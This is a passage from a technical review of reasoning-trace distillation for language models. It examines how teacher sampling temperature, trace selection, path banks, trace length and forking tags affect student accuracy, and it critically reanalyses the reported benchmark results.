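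The finished DASD model was trained on about 448,000 traces and beat larger models trained on more. It scored 83.3% on AIME 2025, while AM-Thinking-v1, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 2.9 million traces, scored 74.4%. The two models had different starting points and teachers, so DASD's methods can't account for the whole difference.

The last stage, mixed-policy distillation, addresses exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use that the Nvidia team also described. The researchers had the student answer 50,000 training questions and stopped each answer at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's. About 15,000 answers hit the limit. They cut each of these at a random point in its second half, had the teacher write the rest, and trained the student on the 12,700 results that passed their filters. This added 0.3 to 0.9 points per benchmark. In a smaller test with 7,700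 such traces, the AIME 2024 score stayed at 83.3% and the AIME 2025 score rose from 74.2% to 74.8%. When the team trained only on the parts the teacher had written, the scores fell to 80.8% and 72.3%, which they take as evidence that the student needs to train on its own text too.

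## Three further tests of the teacher's sampling temperature

Yan and colleagues compared only T = 0.6 and T = 1.0, and two values can't show whether accuracy keeps rising with temperature or peaks and then falls. Panigrahi and colleagues tried eight temperatures with each of their teachers and show a peak inside the range for two of them. *CoT-Factory* tested five temperatures, and the highest gave the best student. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, compared two temperatures under four training settings. Accuracy rose with temperature in two settings, fell in one and hardly changed in the other.

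### GRACE and the peak in the middle

Panigrahi and colleagues ran their temperature experiment in November 2025 with LLaMA-1B, a base model without instruction training, on GSM8K. Each teacher wrote 16 traces per question at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The student trained for four passes over all the traces, including those with wrong answers, then answered each test question 16 times at T = 1.0.

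The student's average accuracy peaked at T = 0.4 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the teacher and at T = 0.8 with the 3-billion-parameter version. The diversity score G-Vendi and the average gradient size both tended to rise with temperature across the whole range, so neither shows where accuracy peaks. Choosing the temperature with the highest G-Vendi would give a value near the top of the range for every teacher, which suits the larger Qwen model but not the smaller one. Choosing the temperature with the smallest gradients would give a value at the bottom of the range, which risks being too low.

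GRACE, the score that the team proposes instead, combines the two quantities. It needs only 512 questions with four traces each, about a sixtieth of the training set, and no training. For every trace, the researchers compute the untrained student's gradient h, keeping its length as well as its direction. They divide the questions into ten parts and hold out one part at a time. The other nine parts give a set of directions u and the share λ of their gradients that lies along each one. A held-out trace then costs

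$$\sum_j \frac{(h\cdot u_j)^2}{\lambda_j+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GRACE is the average cost over all the traces, and lower is better.

Suppose there are only two directions, and 90% of the other traces' gradients lie along the first and 10% along the second. Ignoring ε, a held-out gradient of length 1 along the second direction has a score of 1/0.1 = 10. If a higher temperature evens out the shares to 50% each, the same gradient has a score of 2. But a higher temperature also lengthens the gradients, because the text moves further from what the student would write, and the score grows with the square of the length. At two and a half times the length, the gradient's score is 12.5, higher than at the start. The score can therefore be lowest at a temperature in between.

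Variety lowers the score only for questions unlike the rest. If the held-out gradients in this example had length 1 and followed the same 90/10 or 50/50 split as the others, the average score would be 2 in both cases.

GRACE had its best score at T = 0.5 for the smaller Qwen teacher and at 0.9 for the larger one, in both cases one step above the temperature at which the student's accuracy peaked. Averaged over all the teachers, the correlation between GRACE and the student's accuracy as temperature varied was 75%, compared with 59% for G-Vendi. The correlation for gradient size, with smaller gradients counted as better, was −53%. Since gradients grow with temperature, this suggests that most teachers produced better students towards the upper end of the range, and that the peak at 0.4 is unusual.

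The theory behind GRACE supports it less strongly than these correlations do. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that GRACE limits how much the student's weights, after a single update, depend on any one question. Real training takes thousands of updates, and they found that a student's test loss did not track its accuracy across teachers anyway. They also warn that a teacher that repeats itself would get a deceptively good score, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients. Yan and colleagues saw gpt-oss-120b repeat itself more at low temperatures, so choosing a temperature by GRACE might set it too low for such a teacher.

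### One temperature change under two losses

Ordinary distillation treats each token the teacher sampled as the target. In September 2026, Piskorz and colleagues instead compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. In their design, the sampled text determines only where the probabilities are compared, so temperature can't change the target itself.

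Their teacher was a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had first trained on the task, and the student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The questions came from MedReason, a medical reasoning dataset. They normally sampled the teacher at T = 0.5 because at T = 1.0 it sometimes produced degenerate text, probably because of its reinforcement learning. To test whether this choice mattered, they raised the sampling temperature to 1.0 and left the temperatures in the loss unchanged. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

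| Loss | Learning rate | Teacher at T = 0.5 | Teacher at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1e-5 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| Forward KL | 5e-5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Reverse KL | 1e-5 | 5.7 | 27.0 |
| Reverse KL | 5e-5 | 46.0 | 60.3 |

Kim and Rush derived training on sampled text from forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability.

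The two losses differ in how strongly they correct the student. Suppose the teacher gives token A 90% and token B 10%, while the student gives A only 1%. Under forward KL, the correction to the student's score for A is the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, 0.89. Under reverse KL, the correction includes the student's 1% probability as a factor and comes to about 0.07. A student trained with reverse KL on teacher-written text therefore learns slowly from tokens it would be unlikely to write itself.

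Piskorz and colleagues argue from these formulas that reverse KL works better on text resembling the student's own. They tested this on Countdown by sampling from mixtures of the teacher and the student. Under forward KL, accuracy varied by only 5.2 points across the mixtures at the lower learning rate. Under reverse KL, it fell sharply as the text became more like the teacher's.

If a higher temperature made the teacher's text less typical of the teacher, this could explain why it helped reverse KL on the medical questions. In a second set of runs from the same study, the student wrote the traces, and lowering its temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 again reduced accuracy under reverse KL, from 69.3% to 67.5% at the lower learning rate and from 59.3% to 36.0% at the higher one. So T = 1.0 was better in all four reverse-KL comparisons. Under forward KL, T = 0.5 was slightly better with teacher-written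 traces, and with student-written traces the result depended on the learning rate.

The 14.3-point gain in the last row of the table came in a poor set-up, and even with that gain the student scored about 8 points below the best forward-KL student, whose accuracy barely depended on temperature. The 5.7% and 27.0% scores also varied widely between runs. At T = 0.5, the higher learning rate reduced the forward-KL student's accuracy by 5.4 points, more than twice the reduction from the higher temperature.

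Piskorz and colleagues held the softening temperatures inside the loss fixed, and other studies vary those instead. *Let the Data Decide* uses a fixed body of text with no sampling from the teacher, and its best Pass@128 on MATH-500 came from a temperature of 0.5 on the teacher's target probabilities (69.2%, against 68.4% at 1.0). In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the student write the traces and varied the temperature at which the teacher scored them. A temperature of 0.75 did best in single runs.

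### Writing the missing reasoning for an agent

The agents in *CoT-Factory* (November 2026) work at a computer terminal. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5-4B model to write the reasoning missing from the agents' records. At each step, the model reads the history and the next action, then writes reasoning that could have led to that action. A student then trains on the completed records.

A larger Qwen model first checks whether each piece of reasoning could plausibly lead to the recorded action. Then it splits the text into problems and plans, and checks each one against the history for invented facts and faulty arithmetic. The first version that passes goes into the training set. If eight attempts fail, the action stays in the record but the student doesn't train on any reasoning for that step.

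The researchers scored the students on 50 terminal tasks with three attempts each.

| Temperature | Steps that passed the check (%) | Successful attempts (%) | Tasks solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 67.3 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.3 | 99.5 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 32.7 | 52.0 |
| 0.7 | 99.2 | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 1.0 | 99.8 | 38.0 | 58.0 |

Under greedy decoding, about a third of the steps had no reasoning to learn from, which may account for much of the 12.6-point gap between T = 0 and T = 0.3. The remaining gain of 6.67 points, from T = 0.3 to T = 1.0, amounts to ten more successes in 150 attempts. Each score has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so no single increase from one temperature to the next is convincing. The order of the scores is better evidence, because if temperature made no difference above 0.3, the four scores from T = 0.3 to T = 1.0 would come out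 in rising order only one time in 24.

The paper credits the gain to a wider range of valid reasoning paths. But the training set has only one piece of reasoning per step, so the student never sees two paths for the same situation. Any extra variety has to come across steps, where a higher temperature keeps the writer from repeating the same few patterns of reasoning. This benefit differs from the one in the Fine-tune-CoT experiments, where the student saw up to 64 traces for each question.

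### Why the best temperature differs

Checking after sampling probably explains part of the disagreement. The terminal-agent pipeline makes up to eight attempts per step, so it can discard most of the errors that a high temperature causes and keep the variety. In the same paper, reasoning sampled at the default T = 1.0 without the check gave a success rate of 31.3%, no better than T = 0.3 with the check. Adding the check raised this to 37.3%, and a change to the sampling procedure brought it to 38.0%.

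Filtering on final answers may not have the same effect. Panigrahi and colleagues trained on unfiltered traces, but they report that filtering for correctness did not significantly change their results, so wrong answers may not explain the fall in accuracy at high temperatures. In *CoT-Factory*, having the larger model judge each piece of reasoning as a whole did not help either, with a success rate of 30.6%. Only checking separate statements helped. High temperatures may lower accuracy by introducing faulty steps that are missed when a trace is judged as a whole or by its answer.

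The best temperature also depends on how sharp the teacher's distribution is. The clearest example is the pair of Qwen teachers in the GRACE experiment. They taught the same student the same questions, and the best temperature for one was twice that for the other. The smaller model is probably less certain of each token, so its traces would get worse sooner as the temperature rises.

In *CoT-Factory*, the model that writes the reasoning samples from an artificially sharp distribution. The paper computes each token's score with and without the recorded action in view, then doubles the difference. If including the action raises one token's score from 1 to 2 and leaves another's at 1, the first token's score becomes 3. At T = 1.0, its odds against the other rise from 2.7 to 1 to 7.4 to 1. For tokens that depend on the action, T = 1.0 in this study therefore behaves more like T = 0.5 in a study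 without this step.

Sharpness doesn't explain everything. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more confident, yet Piskorz and colleagues suspect that it caused their medical teacher's degenerate text at T = 1.0. A model can be confident at most tokens and still go badly wrong after sampling one unlikely token.

Student size also fits the pattern. The students that clearly benefited from T = 1.0 had 4 billion parameters in the DASD experiments and, apparently, in *CoT-Factory*. The 1-billion-parameter students gained nothing under forward KL, and in the GRACE experiment they did best below 1.0. A small model may lack the capacity to learn many ways of writing a solution. But none of these comparisons varies student size while keeping the teacher, task and check the same, and the larger students also worked on different tasks and started out far more capable.

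The training loss is the only factor that an experiment isolated. With the same teacher, student, questions and learning rate, raising the temperature lowered the student's score by 2.1 points under forward KL and raised it by 14.3 under reverse KL. The forward-KL rows are the closer match for most distillation projects, which train on text alone, though the student in those runs saw the teacher's full probabilities at every position. A student that sees only sampled text has to infer from the samples which other tokens were likely, so the sampling temperature should affect it more.

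## Choosing fewer or more uniform traces for small students

If a small model can learn only a few ways of writing a solution, the teacher might help it by solving similar problems the same way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* that differently structured traces for similar questions act as noise in the training data. Their method, distillation through reasoning path compression (D-RPC), removes most of these differences.

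One of their examples asks how far Tom can drive in 4 hours if he covers 60 miles in 1.5 hours. Another asks how many widgets a factory makes in 8 hours if it makes 150 in 5. Without guidance, the teacher finds Tom's speed and multiplies, but it sets up a proportion for the factory. Both methods work, but if a training set has 1,000 such questions and the teacher splits them evenly between the methods, the student gets 500 examples of each instead of 1,000 of one. If the student can't tell from the question which method the teacher used, its minimum loss at the point where the methods diverge rises from 0 to about 0.69.

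D-RPC uses one trace per question, so it removes variety between the traces of similar questions. Most of the earlier experiments varied the traces for a single question.

### A shared bank of paths

The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, first labels every training question with a category and an intent, such as "arithmetic" and "compute unit rate". It then solves 5% of the questions, sampled across all categories, and writes a path for each, which is a list of up to three abstract steps, such as "compute unit rate, multiply by count". A clustering algorithm merges intents with similar embeddings, and the bank stores the paths under each category and merged intent.

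For each training question, D-RPC finds the closest intent and retrieves the best-matching paths stored under it. It then prompts the teacher to follow one of them, to change the path only if it can't solve the problem, and to write detailed working under each step. If the teacher uses a new path and gets the right answer, D-RPC saves the path and later adds it to the bank. The student trains on the path, the working and the answer, even when the answer is wrong, as it was for 25.2% of the MATH questions. D-RPC takes about twice as many teacher queries as ordinary distillation.

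### How large the bank should be

Yang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound to argue for a medium-sized bank. Bounds of this kind apply to a model with some random noise in its weights, and they limit its expected loss on new data to its training loss plus a penalty. With n training examples, the bound is

$$L \le \hat L+\sqrt{\frac{2\tau MN}{n}}+\frac{c\,\tau N}{n}$$

Here L̂ is the training loss, τ is the largest possible loss on one example and c is a constant. N grows with the student's loss on the traces before training. The size of the bank enters through M:

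$$M=\log K+H(R\,|\,X,\Pi)+H(A\,|\,X,\Pi,R)+\varepsilon$$

K is the number of paths in the bank. The two H terms are the entropy of the working R, given the question X and the path Π, and the entropy of the answer A, given X, Π and R. Choosing among K paths adds at most log K to the entropy of the training text, so a smaller bank lowers the log K term. But a small bank has no suitable path for some questions, which the researchers expect to raise the slack ε. The best bank size is therefore intermediate.

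The proof doesn't establish that last link. It defines ε as the gap between the student's training loss and the entropy of the text, and a badly chosen path doesn't necessarily widen that gap. The effect of log K is also small. Doubling the bank from 75 to 150 paths adds 0.69 to M. The trained Qwen student's loss on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, was 0.30 per token, or 60 for a 200-token trace, so this would increase M by about 1%.

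The bound also concerns how well the student predicts the teacher's text, which is different from solving problems. On AQUA, a Qwen student trained on the teacher's freely structured traces had a lower test loss than the D-RPC student (0.38 against 0.42) but answered fewer questions correctly (63.0% against 74.0%).

The researchers tested bank size with 2,000 GSM8K training questions. Accuracy was 83.2% with 49 paths, 84.3% with 75, 83.3% with 97, and 82.9% with both 119 and 145. The theory would allow a peak at 75 paths, but the student answered only about 15 more test questions correctly there than with 49 or 97. In a second test, the bank grew from about 50 to 250 paths as the training set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 questions, and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points. The larger bank did no visible harm, although the extra training questions could have hidden it.

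### What the bank adds to the scores

The table gives percent accuracy for two students, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 1.7B. All methods used the same teacher, which wrote at most six sentences for "short reasoning" and chose its own step names for "free steps". DCoT uses three traces per question, SGFT uses structured outlines, and SuperCorrect uses long templates written for mathematics.

| Student | Method | GSM8K | AQUA | StrategyQA | AI2ARC (science) | MATH | Average |
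|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Short reasoning | 84.0 | 64.0 | 73.3 | 87.9 | 41.6 | 70.2 |
| Llama 8B | Free steps | 81.6 | 60.4 | 72.3 | 92.4 | 41.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama 8B | SuperCorrect | 82.4 | 59.5 | – | – | 36.6 | – |
| Llama 8B | DCoT | 81.9 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 80.8 | 45.2 | 68.4 |
| Llama 8B | SGFT | 77.9 | 60.2 | 70.3 | 86.7 | 36.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 8B | D-RPC | 85.4 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 48.8 | 73.8 |
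| Qwen 1.7B | Short reasoning | 77.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 88.8 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 1.7B | Free steps | 73.4 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 1.7B | SuperCorrect | 76.4 | 63.8 | – | – | 42.8 | – |
| Qwen 1.7B | DCoT | 74.0 | 59.7 | 66.2 | 85.7 | 54.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 1.7B | SGFT | 65.4 | 49.1 | 60.3 | 76.0 | 29.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 1.7B | D-RPC | 78.3 | 74.8 | 64.6 | 88.8 | 59.7 | 73.2 |

D-RPC has the highest average for both students and wins nine of the ten comparisons. The table leaves out the students' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether distillation helped them. Toshniwal and his co-authors reported 51.9% on MATH for the same Llama model without this training, compared with 48.8% after D-RPC. The two tests used different prompts, but the student may well have got worse at MATH.

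The paper's controls show that most of D-RPC's lead doesn't come from the bank. These controls use D-RPC's prompt and output format, but the teacher gets either random paths from the bank or none.

| Paths offered to the teacher | Distinct paths, AQUA | Llama, AQUA | Qwen, AQUA | Distinct paths, MATH | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches (D-RPC) | 435 | 67.5 | 74.8 | 868 | 48.8 | 59.7 |
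| Random | 1,678 | 65.8 | 73.9 | 2,541 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
| None | 4,495 | 66.5 | 72.2 | 5,210 | 48.9 | 60.1 |

On MATH, the teacher used six times as many distinct paths without the bank, and the students did just as well. On AQUA, the bank added 1.0 point for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, or about three and six questions out of 254. The prompt and format alone raised scores by 6 to 12 points over free steps. Length is one likely reason for this gain, since D-RPC's prompt allows as many sub-steps as the teacher needs, while the free-steps prompt asks for concise working. Students trained with D-RPC also wrote longer answers.

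The path counts also overstate how much the methods differed, because the paper counts any two different lists of step names as different paths. "Find speed" and "compute unit rate" are the same step for Tom's question but count as two. Much of the variety the bank removed may therefore have been in the step names.

D-RPC does depend on variety between kinds of problem. Its first sample covers every category, the bank keeps separate paths for each intent, and 49 paths did slightly worse than 75. It limits variation only within each kind of problem, so its results don't contradict the finding that a student can gain from several solutions to one question. Researchers could test the two ideas against each other by giving the student one trace for each of several suitable paths. The closest comparison in the paper is with DCoT, which uses three traces per question and was the best of the rival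 methods on MATH for both students, but DCoT also gives the student more text.

The control runs scored one greedy answer per question, so they would have missed the kind of benefit that Zhang's varied traces showed after reinforcement learning.

### Keeping three easy traces per question

*Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* makes the opposite criticism, that the teacher's traces for one question are too similar even at different temperatures. Both criticisms can be true, because a teacher may use one approach for each question but switch approaches between similar questions. The paper's selector, MoRSD, keeps only three traces per question.

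It first drops wrong-answer traces until the share of correct ones reaches a chosen level. Next, it splits each trace into overlapping runs of three tokens and measures the Jaccard similarity of every pair of traces. This is the number of distinct runs the two traces share divided by the total number of distinct runs across the two. It then deletes one trace at random from the most similar pair and repeats this until six are left.

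For example, if each word is a token, "She has 5 plus 3 so 8" and "She has 5 plus 3 giving 8" each contain five three-word runs. They share three of seven distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.43. "Adding 3 to 5 gives 8" shares no runs with either, so its similarity to both is 0. The selector would delete one of the first two sentences and keep the third, although all three describe the same sum. It reliably removes near-copies but can't tell whether a trace uses a new method or only new wording.

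From the remaining six, MoRSD keeps the three traces r with the lowest rationale difficulty:

$$RD(r)=\frac{PPL(a\,|\,r,q)}{PPL(a\,|\,q)}$$

PPL is the student's perplexity on the known answer a, given the question q with or without the trace. If the student gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.05 without the trace and 0.5 with it, the perplexities are 20 and 2, and the difficulty is 0.1. A trace that raises the probability only to 0.1 has a difficulty of 0.5. The denominator is the same for all traces of a question, so their ranking depends only on how predictable the answer is after each trace.

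This favours traces that clearly lead up to the right answer, even if their steps are unsound. In one example, Alice, Bob and Claire swap coloured balls. In the trace with the lowest difficulty, Alice holds the brown ball after the second swap. She should hold the blue one, but the trace still ends with the correct answer.

The table compares Flan-T5 students trained on unselected traces from the teacher with those trained on traces that MoRSD selected. The teacher was text-davinci-002 from the Fine-tune-CoT experiments. Scores are in percent.

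| Student | MultiArith | SVAMP | GSM8K | Date Understanding | Tracking Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 17.2 → 22.8 | 10.7 → 11.3 | 2.6 → 7.0 | 84.7 → 82.9 | 62.2 → 83.6 |
| 250M | 21.1 → 24.4 | 12.3 → 13.7 | 4.4 → 7.0 | 84.7 → 86.5 | 67.1 → 99.6 |
| 780M | 20.0 → 25.0 | 13.7 → 15.0 | 7.1 → 9.7 | 87.4 → 89.2 | 89.3 → 100.0 |
| 3B | 26.7 → 31.7 | 12.3 → 23.7 | 7.6 → 10.2 | 82.9 → 91.0 | 43.1 → 100.0 |

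The paper reports an average improvement of 4.6% across its tasks. Much of the gain comes from Tracking Shuffled Objects, where the unselected baseline was erratic, with the 3-billion-parameter student scoring less than half as much as a much smaller one. On the other seven tasks, the three smaller students gained only 2 to 3 points on average. The paper also reports each student's best score over 10,000 training steps, which inflates all the results.

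The selector's results support using fewer traces but not more uniform ones. When the researchers skipped the Jaccard step, the smallest student lost 7.8 points on MultiArith, 6.7 on SVAMP and 14.7 on Tracking Shuffled Objects, but little or nothing on the other four tasks. Accuracy also rose as they kept more selected traces per question, quickly from one to four and then slowly up to six.

### Long traces and small students

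A trace can also be hard to learn because it is long or complex. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on two sets of solutions to the same MATH questions. One set had short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the other had long ones from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the six Qwen2.5 students.

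| Student size (billion parameters) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on short traces | 19.5 | 34.2 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 54.3 | 59.3 |
| Trained on long traces | 14.8 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 48.9 | 59.2 | 73.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned better from short traces, and larger ones learned better from long traces. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. The two smallest Qwen students also learned slightly more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion. The researchers call this the small model learnability gap. They suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow long solutions, since the gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

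Some of the differences depend on very few problems. The average gives a 30-problem AIME contest the same weight as thousands of MATH problems. Two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points that the 3-billion-parameter student lost with long traces.

The proposed remedy, Mix Distillation, uses one long trace for every four short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9% with this mixture and 43.4% with short traces alone. Kajitsuka and colleagues found a simpler explanation for such gains. The mixed runs used batches ten times as large for the same number of passes, so they made a tenth as many weight updates. When they used the same batch size for ordinary distillation, a 7-billion-parameter student trained only on the large teacher's traces matched or beat one trained on a mixture. Distillation was making these students worse, so fewer updates may simply have limited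 the damage.

Among the tasks where distillation helped, small students learned more from the weaker of two teachers on eight of eleven tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only two of ten when the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning. Averaged over all fifteen tasks, the smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better with the long-reasoning teacher (49.1% against 46.9%), while the 7-billion-parameter student did slightly better with the short-reasoning one, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

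A much stronger teacher usually produced better students, regardless of their size, mainly because it solved more of the training questions and so supplied more traces. On a task about closing brackets, the larger teacher supplied 90 correct traces and the smaller one 49. Over three training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.7% when trained on the larger teacher's traces and 13.0% when trained on the smaller teacher's. When the researchers kept only the questions that both teachers had solved, the average gap between their students on this task shrank from 18.5 points to 3.3.

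### Traces between short and long

Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, looked for a cause in the gradients. Long traces produced larger gradients than short ones at every student size tested, and the difference grew with student size. In students with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the gradients from long traces were also concentrated in fewer directions, while the 1.5-billion-parameter student showed no consistent change. They infer that a larger student can turn a long trace into a few strong, coherent updates. But their 3-billion-parameter Qwen student also had concentrated gradients and scored only 54.1% on MATH-500 after training on long traces, compared with 62.2% after training on short ones, so concentration doesn't distinguish the students that benefit from long traces from those that don't.

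Their remedy is to generate traces of intermediate length by averaging the weights of two related teachers, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in different proportions. As the instruct model's share rose from 0 to 100%, the average answer on MATH-500 shrank from 3,133 tokens to 516. Five of these blends answered each training question at T = 0.6. After a correctness filter, the method kept the one trace with the highest value of

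$$\text{SeqLSS}=\frac{\sum_i S_i(1-U_i)^4}{\sum_i S_i}$$

S is the student's surprise at a token (minus the log of its probability), and U is the total probability the student gives to tokens it ranks higher. If the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its first choice has U = 0 and keeps its full weight, its second has U = 0.5 and keeps 6%, and its third has U = 0.8 and keeps 0.2%. A trace containing only the student's first choices would get the maximum score of 1, however little it taught the student. The score therefore mostly favours text close to the student's own, whereas divergence-aware sampling favours text to which the student gives low probability.

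The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two students with 3 billion parameters.

| Training traces | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| Short only | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| One long to four short | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| Best single blend | 39.2 | 32.7 |
| MI-Distillation | 40.2 | 32.9 |

Here the mixture of long and short traces did worse than short traces alone. All the methods used the same training settings, so this result supports Kajitsuka's explanation of the earlier gain. Choosing a trace for each question scored only 1.0 and 0.2 points higher than the best single blend. The paper gives no scores for the students before training.

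The same tables allow a rough test of uniform style. The researchers also trained the Qwen student on a random choice among the blends' correct traces, which mixes short and long styles across questions. This student averaged 50.1% on GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, while the five students each trained on a single blend averaged 50.0%. On a fifth benchmark, Minerva, the random-mixture student scored 19.2% and the single-blend students scored 22 to 27%. But the students trained with the other selection rules the researchers compared with SeqLSS all scored below 20% there too, so something besides the mixture of styles may have lowered those scores.

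## Variety from prompts, several teachers and control tokens instead of temperature

D-RPC removes most of the alternative methods so that the student doesn't have to choose between them. Another approach is to keep the alternatives and label each one, so that the student can tell which to follow. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) does this with set supervised fine-tuning (SSFT). SSFT puts one of six numbered tags at the start of every training trace and is meant to make each tag trigger a different way of reasoning. A user can then get different attempts by changing the tag, without changing the sampling temperature.

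### Matching traces to tags

Researchers can also assign tags by a fixed rule. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) labels each trace with the teacher that wrote it, then draws the same number of samples under each label. SSFT instead assigns tags question by question, because one teacher may reason differently on different questions.

Each question comes with four traces, and there are six tags. For each of the 24 pairs of tag and trace, SSFT computes the student's average loss per token on the first 1,000 tokens of the trace when it follows that tag. An algorithm then finds which of the 360 ways to give the four traces different tags has the lowest total loss.

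Suppose there are two tags and two traces, and a lower score means a better fit. Trace A scores 0.50 after tag 1 and 0.60 after tag 2, while trace B scores 0.55 and 0.80. Both traces fit tag 1 better. If A gets tag 1, the total is 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30, and if B gets it, the total is 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, so tag 1 goes to B.

The student then trains on all four traces with their assigned tags:

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{4}\log p(r_j\,|\,x,g_{\sigma(j)})$$

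Here x is the question, r_j is a trace and g_σ(j) is its tag. This is the ordinary SFT loss with the tag added to the text before the trace. Each update lowers the loss on the chosen trace-tag pairs, so similar traces tend to get the same tags the next time. In a run with the same four sources for every question, only six of the 360 possible assignments still occurred late in training.

The tags can also remove the extra loss that D-RPC targets, which arises when the student can't tell which method comes next.

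The trained student has several ways of reasoning but no good rule for choosing one. A short reinforcement-learning stage, global forking policy optimization (GFPO), trains it to choose. The model picks a tag, writes a full answer and receives a reward if the answer is correct. GFPO updates only the probability of the tag and uses the text after it only to compute the reward. It takes ten steps on 1,280 questions, with five attempts at each.

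### What the tags add

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the training set had 1,000 questions, each with four traces drawn from a pool of ten. The pool had two traces each from gpt-oss-120b at high effort, the same model at medium effort, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude Opus 4 or 4.1. The teachers were sampled at T = 1.0 and the student at T = 0.7, so SSFT avoids a high temperature only when the student answers. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

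| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 10.4 | 80.4 | 23.4 |
| One trace per question, gpt-oss at high effort | 57.8 | 48.8 | 89.5 | 34.1 |
| Four traces, ordinary SFT | 58.2 | 52.0 | 88.5 | 32.3 |
| Four traces, tags matched at random | 61.8 | 55.1 | 90.0 | 35.3 |
| Four traces, SSFT | 64.1 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 38.9 |
| SSFT, then GFPO | 64.2 | 58.8 | 89.9 | 42.1 |

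The fairest baseline for the last row is ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the full text, which scored 58.9% on AIME 2024 and 52.4% on AIME 2025. The full method scored 5.4 and 6.4 points higher. *Diverse reasoning traces teach LLMs to make better decisions*, the team's account for general readers, gives the AIME 2025 lead as 6.84 points, but that is the gap to SFT without reinforcement learning. GFPO added less than a point in mathematics and 3.2 points in programming.

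Matching accounts for only about half of SSFT's lead over ordinary SFT. With random matching, the tags carry no meaning, and all six led to about the same accuracy. That student still beat ordinary SFT by 3.5 points on AIME 2024 and 3.1 on AIME 2025. Unlike ordinary SFT, random matching keeps a question's four traces in one update and reshuffles the tags each time. Optimal matching added 2.3 and 3.0 points over random matching. Each of these gains is uncertain because each score has a random error of up to 1.6 points and the team reports one trained model per setting.

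Jia and colleagues also plotted Pass@K for up to 32 attempts, and SSFT was ahead of ordinary SFT at nearly every K. On AIME 2025, the ordinary student caught up only at T = 1.0 and with more attempts, and the higher temperature lowered its accuracy on single attempts and six-way votes. SSFT also raised single-attempt accuracy by about six points on both contests.

That rise would lift Pass@K even if the attempts were no more varied. When each student took the most common of six answers, SSFT's lead over ordinary SFT shrank to 1.5 points on AIME 2024 and 3.9 on AIME 2025, partly because two of its six tags triggered shorter and less accurate reasoning. With 32 answers, SSFT led by two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025.

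The tags trigger different behaviour. Answer lengths varied by tag in the same pattern on both contests, which did not happen with random matching. But the tags may separate styles more than methods. When every question had the same four sources, two tags came to correspond to the R1 and Gemini traces, which are easy to recognise. The paper also includes six attempts at an AIME 2025 problem about where a parabola crosses a sawtooth graph. One reads like a formal paper and another like someone thinking aloud, but several use the same two-case algebra and find the same boundary point, so the six attempts follow fewer than six reasoning paths.

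Smaller students gained less from SSFT. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SSFT scored 2.0 points higher than one trained with ordinary SFT on AIME 2024 and 1.2 points higher on AIME 2025, but 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

### Changing the prompt or the language

A single teacher can also produce varied traces if the prompt changes. QR-Distill, the method in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro for six kinds of reasoning on each question: plain reasoning, fine-grained steps, several candidate solutions before a final choice, Python-like pseudocode, backward reasoning that agrees with the forward reasoning, and reasoning that starts with relevant facts.

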